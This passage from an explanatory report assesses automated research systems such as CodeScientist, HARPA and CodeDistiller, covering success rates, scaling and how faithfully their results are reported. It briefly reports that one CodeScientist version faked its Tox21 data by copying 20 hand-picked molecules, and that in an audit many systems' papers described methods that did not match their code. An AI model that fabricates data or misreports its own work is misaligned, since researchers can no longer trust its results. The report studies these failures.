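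The evidence from CodeScientist so far only weakly supports the claim that software can do science autonomously, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the system semi-automated. It better supports the claim that software can turn an idea that a person has approved into a result worth checking.

### A limit of scale or of kind

Jansen and colleagues present CodeScientist's six surviving findings as incremental, and write that they have "no data" on whether more ideas, or riskier ones, would lead to more important discoveries. This way of generating and testing ideas may instead be unable to produce such discoveries at any scale.

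Sakana's measurements support the case for scale. Lu and colleagues found that the AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it used newer models or more computing per paper. Lange and colleagues saw a similar trend with newer models in the Agentic Scientist. But both sets of scores came from an automated reviewer, and a better-written paper can score higher without containing a better discovery. Lu and colleagues also consider it unclear how far AI systems can make great conceptual leaps.

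The HARPA project ran CodeScientist on about 24 times as many ideas as the original 2025 trial. Vasu and colleagues generated 1,222 proposals from 275 highly cited papers in computational linguistics and ran each one five times. They classed 29% of the proposals as successes, 52% as failures and 19% as uncertain. But a success meant only that CodeScientist's own summary described the experiment as faithful to the plan. The shortage of expert labour that had made selection necessary also made it impractical to have experts assess proposals on this scale, so the study cannot show whether more ideas led to more important findings.

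HARPA did produce more workable ideas. In a smaller comparison, CodeScientist successfully ran 20 of HARPA's 40 proposals, against 11 of 40 from an earlier idea generator. Human experts also found HARPA's proposals more feasible and better grounded in the literature, but not more novel. They rated the novelty of HARPA's proposals 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.4 for the earlier generator's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

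Better code examples have helped too. CodeDistiller, which turns public code repositories into working examples, removes much of the work of preparing codeblocks by hand. To measure the benefit, Jansen and colleagues ran two versions of CodeScientist on materials science problems. Both had general examples from the field, and one also had a CodeDistiller example suited to the problem. An expert then compared the code, results and reports for 50 problems without knowing which version had produced them. The expert generally preferred the version with the extra example in more than half of the cases and the version without it in roughly a fifth, and the rest were ties.

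Some of that gain was in faithfulness. One problem called for Tox21, a public dataset on toxic chemicals. The version without the extra example made up its data by copying 20 hand-picked molecules, while the version with it used 6,258 real compounds. The test favoured CodeDistiller, though, because a language model had written the problems around each repository's main purpose and CodeScientist received the relevant example without having to search for it. The expert judged how well the software carried out the experiments and did not assess novelty.

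Getting an experiment to run has probably become easier as well. Both versions completed at least one of two attempts on 50 of the 60 problems. At the original trial's 41% completion rate, either version alone would have done so on about 39 problems. The later test used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a different set of problems, so the gain does not come from the examples alone.

AI agents still struggled with long research projects in 2025. *AstaBench*, which included a version of CodeScientist among its 57 agents, contains tasks that start with an idea and end with code and a written report. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports that on the harder set, where a task typically has 10 to 15 steps, agents completed up to about 70% of individual steps but almost never all the steps of one task. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the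 chance of completing ten in a row is about 3%. Small improvements in reliability can therefore greatly increase the chance of finishing a task. At 95% per step, the chance of completing ten in a row would be about 60%.

Progress has been clearest where a program can score the answer. In Google's audit, the five systems' best solutions beat the human baseline in 21 of 25 combinations of system and problem. These were optimisation problems with a fixed measure of success, whereas CodeScientist's open-ended questions have no such measure. Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to make small improvements to whatever they already have. This looks more like a limit of kind than of degree. They propose involving people and organising the search differently.

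Faithfulness also appears to depend on how a system is built. All five systems in Meng and colleagues' audit used the same language model, but the number of papers whose method matched the code ranged from 3 to 14 out of 15 per system. In AutoResearchClaw, which scored lowest, the component that wrote the paper had no information about how the program worked. ScientistOne checked each claim in its draft against the experimental records and rewrote or removed any unsupported ones.
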